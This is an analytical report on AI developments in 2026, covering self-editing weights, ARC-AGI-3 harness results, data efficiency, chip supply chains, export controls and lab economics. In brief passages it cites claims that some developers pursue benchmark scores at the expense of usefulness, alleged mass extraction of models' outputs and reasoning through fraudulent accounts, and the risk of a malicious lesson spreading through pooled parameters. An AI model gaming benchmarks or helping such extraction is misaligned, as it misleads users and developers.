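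In November 2026, researchers at the University of Illinois and five other universities reported that a 27-billion-parameter model had edited its own weights without any training (The Rio Times, *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, 2026). The model received its weights and some graded mathematics answers, and could test each edit before submitting it. Its best edit raised its score on new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. But it withdrew its edits in five of eight reported sessions, and three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Nobody appears to have replicated the result.

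### Learning unfamiliar games with fixed parameters

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents a collection of original puzzle games that measure how well a system learns something new during use. Each game is played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and contains no words or familiar symbols. The player gets no rules or stated goal, so it has to try things, work out how the game responds, guess what counts as winning and then plan. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two of them finished.

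Scores depend on how many actions the player takes. If a good human player needs h actions for a level and the AI needs a, the level score is

(h/a)²

with a cap slightly above 1. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 percent. Reasoning between actions does not count, so the score measures how much experience a system needs, not how much computation.

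Progress in 2026 was extremely fast. These are scores on games that the foundation does not publish:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, at launch in March | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | about 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software between the model and the game. Astra had the same parameters in both tests, but the harnesses handled its context differently. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and uses compaction, which summarises the earlier conversation when it gets too long.

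OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this matters so much. In July, the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games, as described earlier, and cut the number of tokens it wrote to about a sixth.

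Better memory also reduced the computation Astra needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, depending on how much reasoning it did. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent, even with reasoning switched off, and every setting cost less.

The foundation had good reason to distrust specialised harnesses. In one game, software from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent, but in another game the same software left it at 0. People had built their own knowledge of the first kind of game into the software. The Provider Adapter is different because it contains no strategy for these games and OpenAI uses the same features in its ordinary products. Human players also remember their plans from one move to the next. So 62.7 percent is the better figure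 for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, while 99.9 percent better measures what Astra can learn during use.

Two other near-perfect results deserve less weight because they used the 25 public games, which are easier and which a system's designers can study in advance. NVIDIA's AVO scored 100 percent with Claude Opus 5. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happened in the game.

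With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. In April, the foundation had written that highly efficient adaptation was still well out of reach for machines, and it later acknowledged that it had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. Astra's result is strong evidence that a model can learn new rules quickly without changing its parameters. However, its best run cost about $340 per game, while a human tester earned about $18 for each game completed.

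Astra retained nothing it learned in one game for the next, and most of the games take people only a few minutes. The games also have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most jobs. Training on similar games could also have helped Astra. The foundation suspects that such training helped models with its earlier puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code without being told it.

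### How much data people and models need

Astra needed less experience than a person to learn each game, but only after training on far more data than any person encounters. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million words by adulthood. He estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, or roughly 25 trillion words, which is about 125,000 times what that person takes in.

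One objection is that evolution did the human equivalent of pretraining. Patel replies that the genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. The genome is actually nearer 0.75 gigabytes, at two bits for each of its 3 billion letters, which strengthens his argument. A trained network would not fit in so little space, but good rules for learning could, and Patel thinks evolution stored those. That would explain why people learn efficiently, and would mean that better learning rules for machines could exist.

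He adds that evolution cannot explain why models need so much data after pretraining. Developers hire hundreds of experts to teach a model a single office skill, while an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred teachers. This is his best point, although ARC-AGI-3 limits it. Models seem to need a lot of data to learn a skill by updating their parameters, but very little to learn one in context.

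Another objection is that people also learn from sight, sound and touch. Patel accepts that counting these could raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, DeepSeek's model would have seen only 330 times as much. He replies that blind people and deaf people have the same general intelligence as others without much of this data. But each group still has the other sense, so this shows only that people can manage without one of the senses, which together could still contribute a lot.

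### Why size alone does not close the gap

Larger models learn more from each token, so models may learn less efficiently than people partly because they are smaller. The human brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections, compared with Patel's guess of 5 trillion parameters for a frontier model. But by the Chinchilla formula described earlier, even an infinitely large model would need only about 8.5 times less text.

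The same reasoning works for any constants. When a developer has divided compute optimally, the penalty for limited size is β/α times the penalty for limited data, B/Dᵝ. Without the size penalty, the data penalty could therefore grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the loss rose above its old level. If D′ is the smaller amount of data, the saving is

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The original constants, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, give an 8.5-fold reduction, and the corrected ones give about 7.1-fold. Both are far too small to close the gap, even if counting sensory data narrows it to 330-fold. Increasing a model's size 20-fold, from Patel's 5 trillion parameters to the brain's 100 trillion connections, would cut the data needed by a factor of about 4.5, but training would still take over four times as much compute.

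The calculation assumes that the formula holds far outside the range DeepMind tested, that the two penalties are independent, and that the model is trained on new text rather than the same text many times. It also holds the network design, training method and text quality constant. A model that starts out too small for its data would cut the data it needs by a factor of more than 8.5 by growing. The formula also predicts average loss on text, not the number of examples a model needs to learn a particular job. So Patel is right that making present models bigger will not be enough, but the formula cannot rule out that a different way of training them would work.

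### Whether this is a major obstacle

In June 2025, Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by letting each student play once, then sending them away and writing instructions for the next. No instructions would be good enough for a beginner to play well on the first attempt. Later that year, Sutskever agreed that the problem was serious.

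Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Anthropic benefits from such optimism, but both men also see unpublished research. Others think the problem matters less than Patel believes. Transformer reported that Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argued that continued scaling would produce something indistinguishable from human learning without any special method.

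By late November 2026, the evidence did not support Douglas's prediction if "solved" means that a model gets steadily better at a job over months and keeps what it learns. No leading laboratory appears to have released a frontier model that updates its parameters as it works. The edits in the Illinois study did not even carry over between sessions.

He looks much better by a looser standard. Early in the year, the best models could barely play an unfamiliar game, but by September one could learn such games in fewer moves than people. Software such as AVO has also kept projects going for a week. These results support Lambert's view for tasks that fit into a long context and good notes. Patel's objection still applies to skills that are hard to write down. A useful test would be to put one AI agent in a real job for six months, then compare it with a fresh copy that had only the first agent's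 notes.

### Pooling what copies learn

A model that could keep learning would have an advantage no employee has, because its developer could combine the experience of all its copies. A million copies working for one hour would gain about 114 years of experience between them. Patel has suggested that a model learning every job in the economy at once could become a superintelligence without any further advance in algorithms.

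The simplest way to pool experience from many copies of a model is a shared library of notes. A developer could also train the next version on records from all the copies. If a million copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro each wrote ten tokens a second, training once on a full day's output would take about 2.6 percent of the compute used to pretrain the model. Training on each day's output would therefore be feasible, but after 38 days it would have used about as much compute as pretraining.

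Alternatively, each copy could update its own parameters, and the developer could average the changes:

θ_new = θ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K)/K

where θ is the set of parameters that all K copies started with and Δ₁ is the change made by copy 1. This fails when copies learn opposite things. If one copy learns that its client wants long reports and another learns that its client wants short ones, the average may suit neither. Customers may also refuse to let a developer use their data, and a mistake or a malicious lesson that got into the shared parameters would reach everyone.

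Pooling experience across copies of a model can make up for poor sample efficiency when many copies do the same work. Suppose a model needs 10,000 examples to learn to handle a certain kind of insurance claim, and each copy sees one such claim a week. A single copy would need 192 years to collect the examples, while 10,000 copies could do it in a week. But a system could learn continually, retaining what it learns, and still need 10,000 examples of everything. At a small company with an unusual accounting system and six odd invoices a year, the model would have to learn from those six, because no other copy would have relevant experience to share.

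## Who controls the chips, and what limits supply

Ten thousand copies of a model can pool their experience only if their developer has the chips to run them. Larger pretraining runs, more rollouts and bigger teams of agents all draw on the same supply of chips, and most stages of producing those chips depend on a few companies.

### From design to memory

Nvidia designs the chips that provide more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. Chips designed by Google and Amazon provide much of the rest, and AMD is the other large American designer. To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, based on their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic. A chip twice as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, counts as two.

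Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Google is gaining ground with its own TPU chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, double the previous quarter's total. Those chips equal 2 million H100-equivalents, roughly a third of Nvidia's average quarterly production.

These companies outsource manufacturing, mainly to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity for the most advanced processors (those made at 3 and 5 nanometres). According to Epoch AI, TSMC also essentially controls CoWoS, an assembly step that joins a processor to its memory on a thin slice of silicon. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon.

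High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data much faster than ordinary memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make all of it apart from a small Chinese output. Epoch AI assumes in its production model that Nvidia uses 52 percent of the world's HBM in 2026.

### What holds production back

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM by value, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor silicon. An AI company that wants more processors can therefore outbid phone and laptop makers for existing production lines. But manufacturers have to build new capacity to supply more HBM for AI, because AI companies already buy nearly all of it.

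Packaging was in very short supply in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used almost all of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC then expanded that capacity, and Epoch AI estimates that the designers' share fell to roughly 80 to 85 percent. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* (2026), which relies on the market researcher TrendForce, projects that the packaging shortfall will shrink from about 20 percent early in 2026 to about 10 percent by the end of the year.

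Memory became the main limit as packaging eased. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52 percent of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this spending grew by $30 billion from 2024 to 2025, with HBM accounting for about $20 billion of the increase. Even Nvidia, the largest buyer, is reducing the memory specifications of its flagship chip for 2027. Inc. Russia reports that Micron expects the shortage of memory and storage to worsen in 2027 and 2028. Micron profits when memory is expensive, but its forecast is consistent with Nvidia's decision.

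How long it takes to expand supply depends on the layer of the supply chain. Making a chip takes about five months from the start of work on the silicon wafer, and the cloud company CoreWeave has needed between a few weeks and three months to install one. New factories usually take years to build and equip, and then more time to get defect rates down. Even a very fast expansion of memory production could take three years. Analysts at SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expect China's largest memory maker, CXMT, to increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028.

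Electricity is more likely to delay a data centre than to make it unaffordable, because grid connections and power stations can take years to build, while power is a small part of the cost of computing. SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026) that computing costs around $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, apparently per year. A megawatt running all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours, which at $100 each would cost about $0.9 million. Doubling that price would raise a developer's total costs by less than 10 percent.

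*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if past growth continues, a leading system in 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors. OpenAI's entire computing fleet had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

### Growth to 2030

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a pause between chip generations.

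Current forecasts mostly imply slower growth. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's annual output will rise from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, or about 2.1-fold a year. Dylan Patel expects capital spending to rise from a little over $1 trillion in 2026 to more than $2 trillion in 2028, or at least 41 percent a year. If a dollar also buys 30 percent more computing each year, as it has in the past, the capacity added each year would grow at least 1.8-fold annually.

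These rates are well below the fivefold annual growth of the largest training runs described earlier. A developer can outgrow the chip supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that once this is no longer possible, the whole industry's capital spending would have to more than double every year for the leading developers to keep quadrupling their computing power. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to over $8 trillion in 2030, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

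Progress would continue through a slowdown, because even flat spending would add chips each year and the chips would improve. The slowdown would most weaken the case for larger training runs, although developers who rely on rollouts would face the same limit.

### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The often repeated figure that five companies own over 70 percent comes from this estimate. Epoch AI had earlier put their share at "about two-thirds". Google owns the most, with around 25 percent of all the compute sold since 2022, about three quarters of it in its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*.

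Nobody outside these companies has counted the chips, so Epoch AI estimates who owns them. One of its main sources is what Nvidia tells investors about the share of its data-centre revenue that comes from large cloud companies. The data also miss some owners. The 71 percent figure is a reasonable estimate, but it could be off by several points.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest, mostly from the companies above. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much hardware five developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference together. The last column compares this with the total operating worldwide, which was about 16 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's central estimate.

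| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five used about 38 percent, or about half if installation takes longer than Epoch AI assumes and only 12 million were operating. Much of the rest probably goes to recommending posts and advertisements, running open-weight models, and work in fields such as biology and robotics.

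The claim that OpenAI and Anthropic take about a third of new capacity has a weaker source. Dylan Patel made it about 2026 in the same interview, without giving a calculation. Epoch AI's growth rates allow a rough check. If the world's operating stock triples in 2026, it grows by 32 million H100-equivalents. If the two companies quadruple theirs, they add 8.8 million, or 27 percent of the increase. A third is therefore a little high on these assumptions but quite plausible. The two companies would still hold only about 24 percent of all operating compute at the end of the year.

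That share could rise quickly. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two start with 20 percent of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's total triples. Their share reaches 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent in five. Dylan Patel expects them to get there sooner, because they earn more from each chip than other users and can outbid them.

Anthropic's deal with xAI shows how little it can matter who owns the chips. xAI built the Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to train its own models. It has since agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic, a direct competitor, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

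### Capacity for agents

Counting H100-equivalents can mislead, because peak arithmetic speed is often not what limits a running model. On 18 November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year (90 percent interval 4.2 to 5.1), while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. According to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Epoch AI compared all the AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold up to the second quarter of 2026, and rated each type on its Inference Performance Index. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when an agent already has 262,000 tokens of context stored and each request adds about 1,000 more.

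A rough calculation shows why arithmetic speed matters so little in such work. At the 320 kilobytes per token given earlier for Meta's Llama 3, a context of 262,000 tokens takes up 84 gigabytes. The chip has to read all of this to write one more token:

time per token ≥ 84 gigabytes / memory bandwidth

Nvidia's B300 reads 8 terabytes a second from memory, so each token takes at least 10.5 milliseconds. At the chip's top speed, the arithmetic for that token would take less than a tenth of a millisecond. Newer models store much less per token, but agents still spend most of their time on old context. According to figures Inc. Russia cites from OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many models, over 85 percent of agents' tokens were context the model had already processed.

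Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B300, have much more memory than the previous generation, and that memory is faster. They made up half of the world's peak arithmetic capacity in mid-2026 but about 73 percent of its capacity for agents. In Epoch AI's model, one GB300, a version of the B300, counts as eight of the older H200s.

The 4.6 figure describes what the hardware could do in theory. The index does not account for software quality, and when Epoch AI tested the GB300 with the model Kimi K3, it handled only about half as many tokens as predicted. The growth rate still holds if older chips fall short by the same proportion, but the iXBT article reports no test of this. Growth should also slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next generation to improve on the GB300 by a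 factor of only about 2.2.

This growth also helps learning from experience, since generating rollouts is much the same work as serving users. But RL also has to train on the rollouts, which depends more on arithmetic. Xiaomi's cost figures for RL, given earlier, can combine the two. Suppose rollouts and grading (56.5 percent of the cost) became 4.6 times as fast and training (43.5 percent) became 2.6 times as fast. The whole process would speed up by

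1 / (0.565/4.6 + 0.435/2.6) ≈ 3.4

On the same assumptions pretraining would speed up by about 2.6, so a year of new hardware did more for RL than for pretraining.

However, developers might not use the gain for learning, because chips that generate rollouts can't serve paying customers at the same time. Epoch AI very tentatively estimates that demand for tokens at current prices is growing about tenfold a year, much faster than even the 4.6-fold growth in capacity.

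### Whether rollouts can use scattered chips

People who favour learning from experience sometimes argue that concentrated ownership of chips matters less for their approach, because rollouts do not need one giant cluster. The amount of data that machines must exchange supports this. In pretraining, machines that share the work have to combine their parameter updates after each batch, and a batch often takes well under a minute. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters at one byte each, sending a full set over a fast link of 100 gigabits a second would take about two minutes, so distant machines would spend most of their time waiting. Researchers can reduce the waiting by combining updates less often, but they risk slower learning.

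A machine that only generates rollouts sends back text, perhaps 40 kilobytes for 10,000 tokens. It occasionally needs new parameters, but it can keep working with slightly old ones while the new ones arrive. In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect centrally trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, on rollouts that contributors around the world generated on their own hardware. The method worked, but the model was small by current standards and only modestly better than the one it started from.

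Groups of machines can be far apart, but the chips within each group must be close together because they still need fast links. Even at half a byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes up 800 gigabytes. The best chip from the Chinese company Huawei, the Ascend 950DT, holds 144 gigabytes, so one copy of the model needs at least six of them working closely together.

Rollouts, which are a form of inference, also appear easier to run on varied hardware. Inference has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the prompt, which needs more arithmetic. In decode, it writes the answer, which needs more memory bandwidth. Huawei makes a version of the Ascend 950 for each stage, and uses cheaper, slower memory in the prefill version. Training has been much harder to move to unfamiliar chips. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's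 engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

Decode needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the scarcest component. A developer who switches from pretraining to rollouts no longer needs one huge cluster but depends more on HBM. Even so, companies that rely on experience have still chosen large clusters over scattered chips. Ineffable Intelligence, for example, chose a very large cluster at Google.

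The concentration of chips therefore favours learning from experience only slightly, and mostly for developers outside the largest labs. A university or start-up that cannot afford a frontier pretraining run can download an open-weight model and improve it with RL on the chips it can get. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can use their chips for any of the three approaches, and would probably have an advantage in all three.

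### China's labs under export controls

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips, the lithography machines needed to make them and, since December 2024, high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, for the Chinese market but reported selling none there in one quarter of 2025, as Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes.

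Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI compares it with Nvidia as follows:

| 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million |
| Peak 4-bit speed, Ascend 950 and B300 | 2 petaFLOPS | 13.5 petaFLOPS |
| Memory bandwidth, Ascend 950DT and B300 | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |

Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and most of its 1.5 million chips don't use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Of these chips, 750,000 use slower memory, about 430,000 depend on a stockpile of foreign HBM and smuggled supplies from 2025, and 80,000 depend on newly smuggled HBM. Only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would be about 1 percent of Nvidia's in 2028. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory,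 Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than Nvidia's expected output in 2026.

Some chips reach China despite the export controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling.

One view is that the controls work and will matter more over time. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the sale would provide more than three times as much computing power as Huawei's production for the year. The council also claims that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would still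 leave it at less than half of Nvidia's. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which show Huawei far behind Nvidia but imply that a hundredfold increase would take it far ahead.

On the other reading, the chip shortage has led Chinese labs to use compute more efficiently. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* connects the shortage to efficient open-weight models, which people outside China have adopted, and says that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train new ones. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If the claim is true, large-scale training on Chinese chips has become possible since DeepSeek's failure with R2.

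The results show that Chinese labs are closer to the frontier than their chip supply would predict. The United States has received about seven times as much compute as China. If the world's stock of compute triples each year, China is about 1.8 years behind in compute. Yet DeepSeek placed its V4 model three to six months behind the best closed models, and Epoch AI placed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

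Part of the explanation is that a single pretraining run needs little of a country's compute. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. An H100's peak speed is about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent of the equivalent peak, the site could do the 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining in about three and a half days. Poor software would make it slower, but the shortage probably affects experiments, RL and serving customers more than the final run. Chinese labs can also skip many of the experiments because they are following other labs.

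China's record is therefore good evidence that a lab can follow the frontier with much less compute, though only weak evidence that it could lead that way. It isn't evidence for experience over larger runs, since DeepSeek used a great deal of pretraining and then RL. Huawei's chips look somewhat better suited to rollouts. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2028 output, if it relies on Chinese HBM alone, to reach 3.2 percent of Nvidia's in memory bandwidth and about 1 percent in arithmetic. The best test so far will come when the HBM stockpile runs out. If Chinese labs remain within six months of the frontier in 2028, without large imports of foreign chips or memory, it will be much harder to argue that computing power decides who leads.

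## How competition would change the economics

Leading developers have less time to earn back what they spend when followers stay close behind. A developer pays a large fixed cost to create a model, then a smaller cost each time someone uses it. It can charge well above the cost of use only while customers have no equally good alternative. The length of that period limits how much any company can afford to spend on pretraining, rollouts or research.

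### Recovering the cost of a model

Suppose a developer wants to recover a fixed cost F before its rivals catch up. The sales it needs, S, as a yearly rate, are

S = F / (m × L)

where m is the margin, meaning the share of each sale left after paying for inference, and L is the length of the lead in years.

Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and earns a 60 percent margin. With a four-month lead, the developer needs sales of 5 / (0.6 × 1/3) = $25 billion a year to break even. An eight-month lead halves that to $12.5 billion.

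The example is a little pessimistic, because sales do not stop when a rival catches up. If the model kept selling at the same rate for another eight months at a 20 percent margin, $15 billion a year would be enough. But a rival would probably take some customers as well as force the price down.

Most of the fixed cost is research. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that Anthropic pretrained Mythos, its most capable model of early 2026, on less than 200 megawatts for about two months. At $13 million per megawatt a year, near the middle of the range given earlier for the cost of computing, that run would have cost at most about $430 million. Patel also said that labs have been using about 50 percent of their compute for research, 10 percent for developing the models they release and 40 percent for inference.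 At the same price, research would cost a lab with 3 gigawatts nearly $20 billion a year.

Rivals can copy a better pretraining or RL method without repeating much of the research that led to it. This is a problem for leaders whichever approach they favour, because finding a better RL method takes as many failed experiments as finding a better pretraining method.

### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it estimated the gap at around three months.

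Scores for individual models are much less certain than the average. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. But the uncertainty interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which is wider than the gap Epoch AI is trying to measure.

The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months, similar to the one given earlier for cybersecurity, on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Gradient Flow argues that some Chinese developers pursue test scores at the expense of real usefulness, so the lag could be even longer in ordinary work.

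According to SemiAnalysis, the gap between labs widens and narrows in cycles. A leading lab jumps ahead with a new kind of model, such as the first reasoning models, and the others then work out what it did and catch up. If so, a lab gets most of its advantage just after a breakthrough, and a four-month average understates the value of one.

Assuming a four-month lead overstates how far the leading companies are ahead of one another. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, observed that the top three changed places at least once a month. So neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can rely on going four months without a rival matching its best model. They can still charge well above cost if neither has enough chips to serve the other's customers.

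### What distillation contributes

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange contained 5,000 tokens, at $15 per million tokens, the collection would have cost about $1.2 million. The token count and price are only illustrative, but they show how little copying can cost compared with the original research.

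The figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter, and Fortune (2026) reported them as allegations. Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate and common technique, which leading labs use to make smaller versions of their own models. Google has made a similar complaint. Fast Company Middle East reports that someone allegedly prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times to extract its reasoning.

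AI companies behind the frontier need to economise on compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Nobody has measured how far distillation compensates for that gap.

A follower can distil a leader's model and then improve the copy with its own RL, so distillation need not limit how good the follower's model becomes. Gradient Flow argues that relying heavily on distillation does limit it, which is plausible for a company that does nothing else.

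Competitors can begin distilling a model through a public service only when the leader releases it. Anthropic used Mythos internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. During those four months, outsiders could not train on the model's outputs, but Anthropic also gave up sales.

### Prices, revenue and profit

Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the price of a given AI capability falls five- to tenfold a year, or 40 to 55 percent every four months. A lab therefore can't rely for long on selling what its last model could do. It has to keep offering abilities that customers could not buy before.

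Customers spend more per task because they give AI systems larger tasks. Anthropic's multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. If the price per token fell to a fifth and a customer switched from chats to one of these systems, spending per task would triple.

SemiAnalysis estimates that the average price per token fell sharply over a few months while margins on inference rose from under 40 percent to over 70 percent. If both are true, costs fell much faster than prices. At a 40 percent margin, inference costs 60 cents for each dollar of sales, and at 70 percent it costs 30 cents. So if the price halved, the cost must have fallen to a quarter. The average price probably fell partly because what customers buy has changed, since agents reread a lot of stored context, which is cheap to process.

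Dylan Patel's figures are similar. He claims that a megawatt that costs $10 million to $15 million has brought Anthropic as much as $50 million in revenue. At a cost of $13 million, the margin would be 74 percent. His figures don't confirm the SemiAnalysis estimate, because he founded the firm and both sets of numbers come from its research.

A 74 percent margin on inference is far from a 74 percent profit, because most of a lab's chips serve no customers. If a share s of the compute goes to inference, each megawatt costs c, and each megawatt of inference earns r, then revenue covers the cost of all the compute only when

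r > c/s

If c is $13 million and s is 40 percent, the lab breaks even at $32.5 million. The table applies this to a lab with 3 gigawatts. Anthropic had a little under 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026, and Dylan Patel expects it to have more than 5 by the end of the year.

| Revenue per megawatt of inference | Yearly revenue | Cost of inference | Cost of research and training | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
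| $20 million | $24 billion | $15.6 billion | $23.4 billion | −$15 billion |
| $32.5 million | $39 billion | $15.6 billion | $23.4 billion | 0 |
| $50 million | $60 billion | $15.6 billion | $23.4 billion | $21 billion |

The amounts in the last column still have to cover salaries, data and other costs. Price competition could quickly eliminate the profit, because a 35 percent fall in revenue per megawatt would move the lab from the bottom row to the middle one.

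Dylan Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic began to make a profit in the second quarter of 2026 and that OpenAI was believed likely to follow in the third. At the start of the year, he said, both were still covering losses with investors' money. The table suggests that such a rapid change is possible. But his claims are an industry analyst's estimates, not audited accounts, and what counts as profit can depend heavily on how a company accounts for the cost of training.

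### Whether two labs can outbid everyone

Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take 40 to 50 percent of the compute added in 2027, and says they would take 70 to 80 percent in 2028 if the present trend continues. They would do this by outbidding users who earn less from each chip.

Open-weight models make it more expensive for the two labs to get 70 percent of the world's compute. As he points out, anyone can rent a rack of Nvidia chips, download Kimi and sell its output for more than the rack costs. The labs have to outbid such businesses, and he thinks they would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to do so. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has already sold some capacity at $25 million to $40 million per megawatt.

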